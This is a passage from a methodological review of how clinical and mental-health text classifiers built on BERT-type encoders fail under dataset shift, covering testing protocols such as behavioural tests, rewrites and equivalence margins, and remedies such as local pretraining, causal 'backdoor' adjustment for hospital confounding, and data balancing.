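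Interviews can contain similar cues. Ellie may ask anyone "Have you been diagnosed with depression?", and many people say "yes" to many questions. The question or the answer alone gives little information about the label, but the two together give a good deal. A developer who tested the two sides of the conversation separately could miss this cue.

### Several random seeds

Fine-tuning the same encoder five times shows whether a result depends on chance, mainly when the test text differs from the training data. Over Verma's five runs, DistilBERT's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.0001 on the random test. With topics held out, the standard deviation was 0.024 for F1 and 0.057 for average precision. Running the encoder five times takes five times as much computing, which is usually manageable for a corpus of a few hundred interviews.

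Comparing runs trained with different random seeds does not reveal a failure that every run shares. All five DistilBERT runs had lower average precision on the new topics than the linear model, although their validation F1 averaged 0.9999. A developer could not have detected this from the runs' close agreement on familiar articles.

Repeating fine-tuning with different seeds also understates how much encoders can differ, because teams usually start from one downloaded pretrained encoder. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compares BERT models from the same pretraining run with models from different runs. On HANS examples where the words two sentences share suggest the wrong answer, pairs of models from the same run agreed on 88% of predictions, and pairs from different runs agreed on 82%.

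### Leaving out a whole corpus

In leave-one-corpus-out testing, a developer trains a model on every available corpus but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each corpus. This can expose reliance on cues tied to recruitment, interview scripts or labelling, which the training and test sets share when both come from the same corpus.

Verma trained models on the whole fake-news corpus and tested them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by fact-checkers. The AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and every model was less accurate than always answering "real". The statements average 18 words and the training articles about 415, so some of the drop in performance may come from the change of format.

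Because of differences like these, the test can show that something fails to transfer but not what. It also requires independent corpora with comparable labels, and few exist for health dialogue. For example, training on DAIC-WOZ and testing on all of E-DAIC would reuse many of the same interviews.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separate the possible causes of failure by varying the register, specialty and source collection of medical exam questions one at a time. They also rewrote 100 questions from one collection in the format of another, keeping the answers fixed, to check whether format explained the drop in performance between collections. They tested simple classifiers on the internal vectors of large language models, but the same design would work for encoders.

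### Behavioural tests

Behavioural tests check how a model responds to inputs designed to test specific behaviours. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which applies three types of test to language abilities such as handling negation. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as a person's name, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional test makes a change with a known effect, such as adding a complaint, and checks that the prediction does not move the wrong way.

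Invariance and directional tests compare a model's predictions before and after a change to the input text, so they don't need correct labels. A team can run them on the target clinic's unlabelled messages.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa sentiment classifiers that were 92.7% and 94.8% accurate on a standard benchmark, and the models failed some of the tests at very high rates.

| What the test changes or includes | Example | BERT failures | RoBERTa failures |
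|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | "thanks" becomes "thakns" | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| An opinion that changed over time | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| A question answered "yes" | "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| A question answered "no" | "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8% | 7.2% |

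The results for questions are particularly relevant to consultations, where patients often deny a symptom by answering "no". A clinical version could use templates such as "Any thoughts of harming yourself? No." It could also test past symptoms ("I used to get panic attacks") and relatives' symptoms. These failure rates come from short sentences about airlines, so they don't predict how often a symptom classifier would fail.

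Behavioural tests find only the faults that someone thinks to look for. CheckList's templates and list of abilities help testers think of more. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, adapted the idea to clinical notes. They took three BERT-type models whose pretraining had included medical text, each fine-tuned to predict diagnoses and death in hospital from admission notes. They then rewrote the patient's age, gender or ethnicity in each of 9,829 test notes, left the rest alone and compared the models' average predictions.

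The three models had almost the same AUC for predicting death (0.843, 0.840 and 0.826), so a clinic choosing by AUC would not have seen how differently their predictions varied with age. CORe's predicted risk followed the pattern of deaths by age in the training data, whereas BioBERT's hardly changed until the note described a patient over 90.

van Aken and colleagues did not check the altered notes against a correct answer, because none exists for a patient whose age someone has edited. Past treatment may also have been biased, which would make the recorded outcomes a doubtful standard. The test therefore shows that a prediction changed, and a clinician has to judge whether it should have.

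### Rewriting the same case in another register

Paired rewrites extend the invariance test by changing the register or dialect of a whole text while keeping the clinical facts the same. If the model's answer changes, the wording is the likely cause. Of these tests, this one takes the most work because people have to check that the facts haven't changed.

Xia listed the facts of each case before rewriting it: when the problem began, what set it off, the main symptom, accompanying symptoms and important negative findings. Any rewrite that departed from the list was rejected and redone. Clinicians who had not done the translation compared the facts again for the English versions.

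Clinical text rewritten to test a model should also keep the patient's degree of certainty. The rewriting prompt in *Possible or Definite?* (2026) forbids turning hedged statements into definite ones. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had a language model make patients' messages sound less sure by adding words such as "maybe" and "possibly". These words change more than the style, because "maybe it started yesterday" gives a doctor less information than "it started yesterday".

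Medical students in the study answered the same questions as the models about every version of each case. The students recommended fewer tests and more self-care when a case was rewritten as a conversation or a summary of a conversation. This suggests that the new format hid or softened some of the facts, so a model that changed its answer in the same way was not necessarily wrong.

Rewrites also have to differ enough from the original to test anything. *HerHealthEval* (2026), a set of women's health cases, first used templates that made the wording too similar across registers. Its final procedure checked that the versions differed and kept their meaning, and then had people review them. Length also needs checking, because an encoder that cuts off long text could lose different facts from two versions of the same case. In Xia's English cases, the typical polite version had 814 characters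 and the neutral one 417.

### Why shared words are a poor check

The easiest way to check whether a rewrite keeps the original's meaning is to count the words they share, but this can give the wrong answer. Adding "never" before "spreads" in "the pain spreads to my left arm" reverses the meaning, yet the two sentences share seven of their eight distinct words, an overlap of 0.88. "It goes down into my left arm too" means much the same as the original, but their overlap is only 0.25.

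*Style Transfer Through Back-Translation* (2018) reports that standard overlap scores and similarity between sentence vectors both capture preserved meaning poorly. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) describes alternatives, including a method that generates questions from the original text and checks whether the rewrite gives the same answers. This is closer to what a clinician would check, but it depends on asking about the facts that matter.

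Xia shows how large the error can be when researchers use keywords to check a model's output. When the patient's text used simple vocabulary, the share of listed facts found in the models' answers appeared to fall by 6.85 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the main symptom, where the match rate fell from 40.4% to 10.7%. The models had repeated the patient's own phrase, such as a heavy pressure in the chest, instead of the medical term on the list.

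Xia's preferred alternative is described as semantic similarity, but it too counts shared words or pairs of characters. It compares two answers with each other and uses repeated runs on the same text to measure ordinary variation. A case-by-case review of one model's answers gives better evidence that the meaning survived. The wording of the main diagnosis changed in 22 of 400 cases, but only in detail.

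### When a difference is small enough to ignore

Finding no significant difference between two versions does not show that the model treats them alike, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. *Say It Another Way* (2025) adds that predictions can change in both directions and cancel out in the average, as happened with RoBERTa on rewritten AAVE.

Equivalence testing requires positive evidence of similarity. Before seeing the results, the team chooses a margin, the largest difference it would accept. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains a common procedure, which assumes that the true difference is at least as large as the margin unless the team can reject that assumption using the data. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin.

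Suppose a classifier's accuracy is three points lower on rewritten messages than on the originals, and the team has set a margin of five points.

| Pairs of messages | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | 90% interval for the change | Test for any difference | Within five points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 6 | −6.5 to +0.5 | p = 0.24 | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 120 | 60 | −4.1 to −1.9 | p < 0.001 | Yes |

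With 200 pairs, the difference is not significant, but the true loss could still exceed five points. With 2,000 pairs, the difference is significant but small enough for the team to accept. *NOLLI* (2026) reports the second pattern for four language models solving puzzles in English and Korean, with statistically detectable gaps well inside a ten-point margin. In both rows of the table, 9% of individual answers changed, and the team should report that figure alongside the average.

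The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) found that small changes in the margin greatly altered how many comparisons counted as equivalent. For a clinical classifier, the margin should reflect harm, for example how many extra missed patients a clinic would tolerate. Xia set the margin for output similarity at about three times the width of the confidence interval for ordinary variation between runs. That width depends on the number of cases in the study, not on harm to patients.

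Xia also set a three-point equivalence margin for diagnostic accuracy. Every average difference fell within it, but for five combinations of model and register the confidence interval extended beyond it by up to 1.83 points. Xia argues that effect size is the better guide here, although the study did not establish equivalence for those five combinations under the rule set in advance.

### Can the model's own confidence raise the alarm?

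A model's confidence is easy to collect and needs no new labels, but it does not reliably warn of errors. The encoders that Pall and Yadav applied to Twitter text stayed highly confident as their accuracy collapsed.

Calibrating a model on familiar data does not ensure that its probabilities are reliable on new tasks. Deka (2026), in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, trained a biomedical encoder on a mix of tasks and applied temperature scaling. The calibration error was about 6% on the training tasks and 16% to 17% on three tasks left out of training. A hospital that relied on the first figure would trust the model's probabilities too much on new tasks.

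Other ways of estimating uncertainty also weaken as text moves away from the training data. In *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty under Distributional Shift on Dialogue Dataset*, Lee, Park and Choi (2021) tested a BERT model that picks the right reply in everyday conversations. They replaced a growing share of words with synonyms absent from the training data, or deleted more and more of the earlier turns. Accuracy fell and calibration error rose as the changes grew. Averaging five separately trained models performed best under these changes. Some of the loss probably came from the test itself, because they found that replacing words had often damaged the meaning.

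Confidence can still help rank questions by how likely the encoder is to get them wrong. When Deka passed the 20% of questions on which the encoder was least confident to a large language model, the score rose from 59.5 to 68.4, compared with 62.1 for the language model alone. But Deka chose the 20% cutoff after the fact on the test questions, and the encoder had been trained on most of the tasks.

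An out-of-distribution detector measures how much a text differs from the training data, for example by the distance between its vector and those of the training texts. Unfamiliar wording can trigger the detector even when the classifier is right. A message in dialect may look very unusual and still be classified correctly, while a familiar follow-up question can be misclassified without looking unusual at all. Detectors based on distance also share the limits of the comparisons between specialties and hospitals, where distance did not reliably predict the loss in performance and could not reveal a change in labelling rules.

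A team needs labelled messages from the new setting to test whether a detector catches a classifier's errors. Suppose the detector flags 40 of 200 messages, and the classifier misclassifies 12 of those and 24 of the other 160. The error rate is twice as high among flagged messages (30% against 15%), so the flags are somewhat useful for predicting errors, but the detector misses two-thirds of the errors.

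### A protocol for one corpus and 200 messages

A team might have one corpus of health dialogues and 200 labelled messages from the clinic where it hopes to use the model. Working in the following order keeps those messages a fair test of the model.

1. Check how the clinic's messages were chosen and labelled. Ideally, they are a random sample with one message per patient, and two clinicians labelled them independently by the same rules as the corpus. Then put them aside.
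2. Remove exact and near-duplicates from the corpus. Split it by patient, and also by therapist, site or topic if the records allow.
3. Train a word-counting model and a model on each part of the input that should not suffice. If either comes close to the encoder, look for the cue and remove it if possible.
4. Fine-tune the encoder with five seeds. Choose the settings and the cut-off using the corpus alone.
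5. With a clinician, write behavioural tests for negation, past symptoms, relatives' symptoms and spelling mistakes. Rewrite some corpus texts as patient messages and check them against a list of facts.
6. Write down the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity. Then run the finished models and the word-counting model on the 200 messages, once.

If the team uses the 200 messages to adjust the cut-off or train the model, they can no longer use the same messages to get an unbiased estimate of how well the result works. That may well be the best use of 200 labels, but the team would then need other messages for testing.

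A test on 200 messages can reveal a large drop in accuracy, but it is too small to confirm that a model works well. If the classifier gets 160 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 74% to 85%, which rules out the 90% it might have scored on the corpus. If it gets 172 right, the interval is 81% to 90%, so the team can't tell whether accuracy has fallen by several points or not at all.

Sensitivity is much less certain because only the positive messages count towards it. The table assumes that the classifier finds 80% of them.

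| Share of messages that are positive | Positives among 200 | Found | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 48 | 68% to 88% |
| 10% | 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 5% | 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |

With 20 positive messages, the classifier would have to find all of them to put the lower end of the confidence interval above 80%. Results for small groups of patients, such as 20 speakers of a dialect, are equally uncertain. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within five points either way, the team needs roughly 250 positive messages. If a tenth of the clinic's messages are positive, the team would have to label about 2,500.

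## What reduces the loss?

Different remedies address different causes of the performance loss. Extra pretraining on a clinic's unlabelled text can help an encoder with unfamiliar wording, but it can't correct for a difference in how the clinic defines depression. Labelled texts from the clinic can help with both problems, but clinicians have to spend time labelling them. Few researchers have tried any remedy on health dialogue, so most of the evidence comes from clinical notes, radiology reports and Reddit posts.

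### More pretraining on local text

Domain-adaptive pretraining continues the masked-word training on unlabelled text from the target setting before fine-tuning. The vocabulary of word pieces stays the same, but the network trains on predicting local abbreviations and phrasing.

*Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2025) tests whether masked-word training on hospitals' own unlabelled reports helps encoders classify brain MRI reports as describing a normal or an abnormal brain. The reports came from two London hospital trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas'. The researchers used eight published encoders, from the original BERT to two versions of RadBERT, which had extra pretraining on over four million radiology reports. They gave some copies masked-word training on 108,726 unlabelled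 reports from King's or on 194,467 from both trusts, and gave other copies none. They then fine-tuned all the models on labelled reports from King's only, and tested them on 545 other King's reports and 283 from Guy's.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, in percent.

| Encoder | King's, no extra pretraining | King's, pretrained on both | Guy's, no extra pretraining | Guy's, pretrained on King's only | Guy's, pretrained on both |
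|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.5 | 97.0 | 90.2 | 95.6 | 96.1 |
| PubMedBERT | 95.7 | 96.8 | 92.6 | 95.2 | 95.9 |
| RadBERT (San Diego version) | 96.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 | 95.9 |
| Average of all eight | 95.3 | 97.0 | 91.8 | 94.9 | 95.5 |

Without extra pretraining, the average encoder scored 3.6 points lower at Guy's than at King's. Pretraining on both trusts' reports cut that gap to 1.5 points. It raised the average score at Guy's by 3.78 points (95% interval 3.15 to 4.41), reducing errors on the 283 Guy's reports from about 23 to about 13. The interval reflects differences between encoders and training runs, all tested on the same 283 reports, so it understates the uncertainty about other reports.

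A word-counting model scored almost as well at Guy's (92.3) as at King's (92.6). The encoders without extra pretraining scored nearly three points higher than it at King's but slightly lower at Guy's.

Before the extra pretraining, biomedical and radiology models beat BERT and RoBERTa, and the San Diego RadBERT was the best at both trusts. After it, Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference among the eight encoders (p = 0.12 at King's and 0.16 at Guy's). This doesn't prove that they are equivalent, but their scores at Guy's differed by at most 1.5 points, or about four reports. A hospital with plenty of its own text to pretrain on therefore has little reason to search for the best specialised encoder.

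The researchers call the method "hospital-specific", but pretraining on King's reports alone gave 3.17 of the 3.78 points gained at Guy's. Both trusts are specialist neuroscience centres in the same city, so the encoders may mainly have learned how British neuroradiologists write. Closeness to the target mattered more than volume. The researchers estimate that RoBERTa needed only 5,633 King's reports to match RadBERT's score at King's, and 12,267 to match it at Guy's, although RadBERT had trained on 4.42 million American reports of every kind. Even 1,000 local reports appeared to help, and each doubling of the number of reports added about the same gain.

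Extra pretraining may help most when labels are scarce. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on 547 reports to detect seven kinds of abnormality. With extra pretraining, its balanced accuracy rose from 68.9% to 87.9% for masses, such as tumours, and from 55.9% to 77.6% for blood vessel abnormalities. They ran this test only at King's, on 137 reports. It shows that pretraining on local text can partly make up for missing labels, but not that the gain would transfer elsewhere.

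These results come from favourable conditions. The same two neuroradiologists labelled both trusts' reports by the same criteria, so the meaning of "abnormal" did not change. Masked-word training doesn't use the labels, so it can't teach a new definition. It also leaves shortcuts in place, because an interviewer's follow-up questions still predict the label during fine-tuning. ClinicalBERT's extra medical text and the Arabic encoders' extra tweets each brought at most a small gain. Clinics may also have few transcripts, though patient messages are easier to collect.

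### Labels from the new setting

Fine-tuning on labelled local text can correct for new wording, a new mix of cases and a new definition at once. In the cross-platform audit, a few hundred labels raised AUC by about 0.2, but the gains were much smaller in a larger study of hospital notes.

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, using the notes that doctors write at admission. Their model, which they call a large language model, is a BERT-sized encoder with 109 million weights, pretrained on 7.2 million notes from one New York hospital system. They fine-tuned one copy on 161,773 notes pooled from the system's four hospitals and a separate one on each hospital's notes. They then tested all the models on new patients from the following six months.

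| Hospital | Own notes | AUC, pooled model | AUC, local model | Relative change in AUC | Calibration error, pooled | Calibration error, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | −0.87% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | +0.25% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | +2.39% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | +11.74% | 0.42 | 0.22 |

Local fine-tuning raised AUC at three of the hospitals and lowered it slightly at the largest. The paper's summary gives the gains as 0.25% to 11.74%, but these are relative changes, and the absolute gains were 0.002, 0.017 and 0.060. The largest gain took Hospital 4 from chance to slightly above it, which is still too poor to use. Better calibration at three of the hospitals may be the more useful result.

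The pooled model's AUC at Hospital 4 was 0.709 on notes from the same period as the training data and fell to 0.512 only on later patients, so the hospital's differences from the others probably don't fully explain the failure. The hospital supplied about 2% of the training notes. If it supplied the same share of the later notes, its test set had roughly 440 notes and 60 readmissions. With so few, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the sizes of both the drop and the recovery are uncertain.

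The study compares local training with pooled training that already included the local notes, so it doesn't measure how well a model works at a hospital whose notes it wasn't trained on. It shows that a model can perform worse at a small hospital when that hospital's notes make up a tiny part of a large pool. Rahman and colleagues also tried adding notes from other hospitals that resembled the notes at Hospitals 3 and 4. This raised AUC by about 0.04 at each hospital on notes from the training period, but lowered it on later patients. Grouping similar notes and training a model for each group performed worse than pooled training at three of the four hospitals.

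Mixing sources can work better than this when the pool is balanced and all sources use the same labelling rules. The SciBERT model trained on oncology, cardiology and pulmonology sentences together matched or beat the models trained on each specialty alone.

The number of labels needed depends on the task. For readmission, AUC rose most steeply between 100 and 1,000 labelled notes and more slowly after 10,000. For the brain scan reports, RoBERTa's performance levelled off at about 1,400 labels, though those came from King's, not from the new hospital. Readmission prediction may have kept benefiting from more labels because an admission note contains only hints about a future readmission, whereas a scan report usually states whether the scan is abnormal. The number of labels is not the only factor, since equal numbers of notes from Hospitals 1 and 2 gave consistently better results at Hospital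 1.

No study here measures the number needed for depression in dialogue. The audit is a poor guide because its labels had also changed meaning. A clinic whose labels match those of the training corpus should see a smaller gain than the audit did.

### When one hospital supplies most of the positive cases

Pooling data from several places can create a new shortcut. The Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC) combines sections of clinical notes from the University of Washington and from MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive care collection. These sections describe a patient's circumstances, such as work, housing and drug use. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) gives these counts for notes that record drug abuse.

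| Source | Notes | Record drug abuse | Do not | Share that do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | 2,528 | 1,040 | 1,488 | 41.1% |
| MIMIC-III | 1,877 | 371 | 1,506 | 19.8% |

Washington supplies 74% of the positive notes but only half of the negative ones. The odds of drug abuse are therefore 2.8 times as high for a Washington note as for other notes, regardless of its text. Any sign of which hospital a note came from, such as a local abbreviation or heading, helps predict the label. Ding and colleagues call this confounding by provenance. They think the difference probably reflects how the notes were chosen rather than how common drug abuse is in each place, since the Washington notes came from patients with chronic pain.

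A model that has learned this link will overestimate drug abuse if Washington later sends notes from all its patients, and a random held-out test will not reveal the problem.

Backdoor adjustment tries to break the link. The name comes from causal inference, where a common cause of two things opens a "back door" between them. Here the hospital affects both the wording and the label. The method computes

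P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z)

where x is the text, y the label and z the source. During training, the classifier receives the source as an extra input, so that it can attribute the difference in rates to the hospital instead of to the hospital's vocabulary. To classify a new note, it calculates one probability as if the note came from Washington and another as if it came from MIMIC, then averages them using each source's share of the training data.

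Suppose those two probabilities are 60% and 35%. Washington supplied 57% of the corpus, so the adjusted probability is 0.57 × 60% + 0.43 × 35%, or about 49%. It no longer depends on where the note came from, unless the wording still reveals the source.

Ding and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression, using either a list of which words appear in the note or vectors from a frozen Sentence-BERT, a BERT variant trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. In the training data, 50% of Washington notes and 20% of MIMIC notes were positive. The researchers then varied those rates in the test data, keeping the overall rate fixed, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve.

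The adjustment helped when the positive cases shifted towards MIMIC, reversing the pattern in the training data. At the largest shifts, it was better by 0.02 to 0.04 with word lists and by 0.04 to 0.06 with Sentence-BERT. When the positive cases shifted further towards Washington, the adjusted models were worse by 0.01 to 0.02, as expected, because the shortcut becomes more accurate and the adjustment discards it. The method is therefore useful when the old pattern might reverse, but it performs slightly worse if the pattern continues.

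In *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) measured how steeply performance changed as the test data became less like the training data. In one setting, adjustment reduced this slope for Sentence-BERT from 0.035 to 0.005. It had less effect on vectors from Llama 2, a large language model.

Both papers used a frozen encoder. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, tried backdoor adjustment on a fully fine-tuned BERT model. On SHAC, its accuracy for the worst-classified group of notes was 0.52, compared with 0.83 for plain fine-tuning. On four other datasets, it was worse on two, slightly better on one and clearly better on one, where the task was to predict deaths in hospital (0.39 against 0.28). The researchers used only default settings and say that the method was never meant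 for fully fine-tuned networks. One possible reason for the poor results is that full fine-tuning can still encode the hospital's style in the text vector, even when the source is supplied separately. They still suggest trying the method when a model proves sensitive to its source.

### Balancing the training data

DeconDTN is a software toolkit that varies the link between source and label and compares 19 training methods under the same conditions. In its main experiment, about 80% of the training texts from one source are positive, compared with about 20% from the other. The test data reverse those rates but keep the overall share of positives and the size of each source the same. A model that recognised only the source would be right about 80% of the time on data like its training set and about 20% of the time after the reversal.

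The simplest remedies, downsampling and upsampling, worked best. Downsampling discards training texts until the label is equally common in each source, and upsampling repeats the scarcer texts instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy after the reversal for the three clinical tasks, averaged over five runs. In the last task, the patient's sex takes the place of the source.

| Task and what the label was tied to | Plain fine-tuning | Upsampling | Downsampling | Final layer retrained on balanced data |
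|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse, tied to hospital | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Death in hospital, tied to route of admission | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Death in hospital, tied to patient's sex | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Downsampling beat plain fine-tuning on all six tasks, three of them non-clinical, by 0.04 to 0.27. More elaborate methods, such as training the encoder so that a second network cannot identify the source, gave small and inconsistent gains. LISA, which blends pairs of examples in a way that also balances the data, came closest to downsampling. Stopping training early did not solve the problem, even when the researchers used the reversed test data to choose the stopping point.

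Balancing reduced the loss but did not remove it. In both mortality tasks, worst-group accuracy remained at about 0.5 or below, no better than chance. Drug abuse was the easiest task throughout, probably because the notes usually state it outright, so the model can rely less on the style of the hospital's notes.

The last column of the table shows the best health evidence on freezing layers. The method fine-tunes the whole encoder, then freezes it and retrains only the final layer on balanced data. On the clinical tasks, it changed worst-group accuracy by between −0.02 and +0.09, less than balancing the data from the start did. Freezing the encoder throughout training avoids feature distortion, but it worked badly on the pathology reports and the Chinese interviews.

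Discarding data does more harm in a small corpus. To equalise the rates of positive notes from Washington and MIMIC in SHAC, a team could drop about 673 of Washington's 1,040 positives, which is nearly half of all the positives. It could instead keep every positive and drop about 975 of MIMIC's negatives. In a corpus of 189 interviews, similar cuts might leave too little to train on, and repeating the scarcer interviews would be safer.

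Balancing also requires a recorded source for each text and examples of both labels from every source. It can't help with the fake-news corpus, where every genuine article came from Reuters, or with a depression corpus whose patients all come from a clinic and whose controls all come from elsewhere. The toolkit's tests use the same two sources for training and testing, so they don't measure how well a balanced model would do at a third hospital.

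### Restricting the classifier to symptoms

Balancing removes a known shortcut. Limiting what the classifier can use makes it less likely to rely on unknown ones. Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, limited their classifier using the nine symptoms of the PHQ-9.

The researchers began with lists of phrases for each symptom, such as "can't sleep", and collected Reddit posts that contained them. They filtered out posts that negated the symptom, described someone else or were cheerful. They trained nine small networks on the remaining posts, one for each symptom, with BERT's vectors as input. They then froze these networks and trained a depression classifier whose only input was the nine symptom scores for each of a user's first 400 posts. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier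 directly on BERT's vectors.

All three test collections come from Reddit. RSDD and eRisk count users as depressed if they said they had been diagnosed with depression. TRT compares members of a depression forum with users of AskReddit, a general question forum.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC, symptom scores | AUC, BERT | F1, symptom scores | F1, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | TRT | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
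| TRT | eRisk | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| RSDD | RSDD | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| eRisk | eRisk | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| eRisk | RSDD | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| eRisk | TRT | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

BERT did better than the symptom model on every collection it had trained on, but the symptom model did better on average across the six transfers, with an F1 of 0.43 to BERT's 0.36 and an AUC of 0.83 to BERT's 0.80. A version of the symptom model that passed on the detectors' internal vectors instead of their nine scores had nearly the same averages, and its F1 was significantly better than BERT's in five of the six transfers.

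The symptom model's advantage comes mostly from the comparison between models trained on TRT, where the forum itself is a strong shortcut. It had no advantage when trained on RSDD. Part of the F1 gain also comes from where the cut-off was placed. BERT trained on TRT ranked eRisk users about as well as the symptom model did, with an AUC of 0.84, but its F1 was only 0.15, so its cut-off must have been very poorly placed.

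A variant tested by Nguyen and colleagues supports the idea that the restriction itself reduces the loss. They added a tenth score that the classifier could use for anything predictive. This raised F1 within every collection, but in the move from TRT to RSDD the AUC fell to 0.59, below BERT's 0.66. One unrestricted score was apparently enough for the classifier to use the shortcut again.

The method depends on the accuracy of its symptom detectors. On 900 human-labelled posts, their F1 ranged from 0.54 for loss of interest to 0.87 for eating problems. The detectors were trained on Reddit posts, and the researchers expect their models to fail on other sources, such as clinical notes. Restricting a classifier to symptoms also assumes that patients express them in similar ways, which the Facebook study of Black and White users calls into question.

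*Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) takes the same approach to interviews, using a model that generates text. The model summarizes the patient's symptoms from a transcript and estimates a score for each questionnaire item. The researchers developed it on interviews with PHQ-8 labels and applied it without retraining to CMDC, the Chinese interviews labelled by the PHQ-9, adding only an instruction for the extra item on suicidal thoughts. Applying the questionnaire's usual cut-off to the total score gives the label, so each corpus doesn't need a new cut-off. But if the transcript includes the interviewer's questions, a question about therapy could still raise the estimated scores.

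### Synthetic conversations

A language model can write training conversations where real ones are scarce or private. The developer chooses a scenario and its label, and the model writes a matching dialogue or message. In principle this prevents the diagnosis from being confounded with the source of the text, because the developer can generate every diagnosis in every register. The developer can also request rare cases, spelling mistakes and transcription errors.

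In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) survey this work and add 13 case studies of their own, including nurse handovers, ambulance reports and patients' messages. Fine-tuned encoders often matched or outperformed language models given no training examples. In the ambulance study, training on deliberately degraded text made models more robust.

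Most of the studies Apartsin and Aperstein survey both train and test the model on synthetic text. This has the same weakness as randomly splitting one corpus, since the training and test text come from the same generator. Apartsin and Aperstein warn that simple prompts tend to produce stereotyped phrasing. If the generator gives depressed patients a few stock expressions, an encoder can learn those and score very well without being able to recognise a real patient's account. Evidence from models trained on synthetic conversations and tested on real ones is still limited. Collections of carefully annotated real consultations hold only tens to a few hundred encounters, and most of the channels in the survey, such as ambulance reports and nurse handovers, have no public collection of real text.

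## Do newer encoders and large language models avoid the problem?

Newer encoders accept longer texts and split fewer medical words into pieces, but they go through the same fine-tuning on the same labels, so they can learn the same shortcuts. A large language model that works from instructions alone never trains on the labelled corpus, so it can't learn that corpus's shortcuts, but its accuracy can still depend on how patients word their symptoms.

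### ModernBERT and its medical versions

ModernBERT (2024) was trained on two trillion tokens and has a vocabulary of 50,368 tokens, compared with BERT's 30,000. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it and five older encoders to distinguish people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy controls, using data from ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. ModernBERT did best, with 72% accuracy and an AUC of 0.84. Without further training, its accuracy was about 55% on BrainLat, a dataset from several Latin American countries, where guessing would give 50%.

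This result is weak evidence about clinical language because the texts are not clinical notes. The researchers turned tables into sentences such as "The patient's sex is: male". The ADNI sentences list results from memory, clock-drawing and daily-living tests, while the BrainLat sentences list results from two other cognitive tests, so ModernBERT's inputs changed. The definition of "impaired" changed too, because the impaired group in BrainLat had Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia, not mild impairment.

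Full fine-tuning on BrainLat raised accuracy to 84%, but that figure may be too high because the researchers filled in missing values, such as age, with values calculated from the person's own diagnostic group. This leaves a trace of the diagnosis in the text, which a model fine-tuned on BrainLat could learn.

Two teams have continued ModernBERT's pretraining on medical text. *Clinical ModernBERT* (Lee, Wu and Chiang, 2025) used research abstracts, MIMIC-IV notes and descriptions of medical codes. Sounack and colleagues added 50.7 billion tokens of biomedical papers to their 20 clinical datasets, and expected the mix of institutions to help their encoder generalise. It beat earlier medical encoders on their benchmarks, but each time they fine-tuned and tested it on texts from the same collection. At least three of the five collections share sources with the pretraining data, so the encoder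 had probably already trained on some of the test texts, without their labels. The benchmarks therefore don't measure how well it would work at an unfamiliar hospital.

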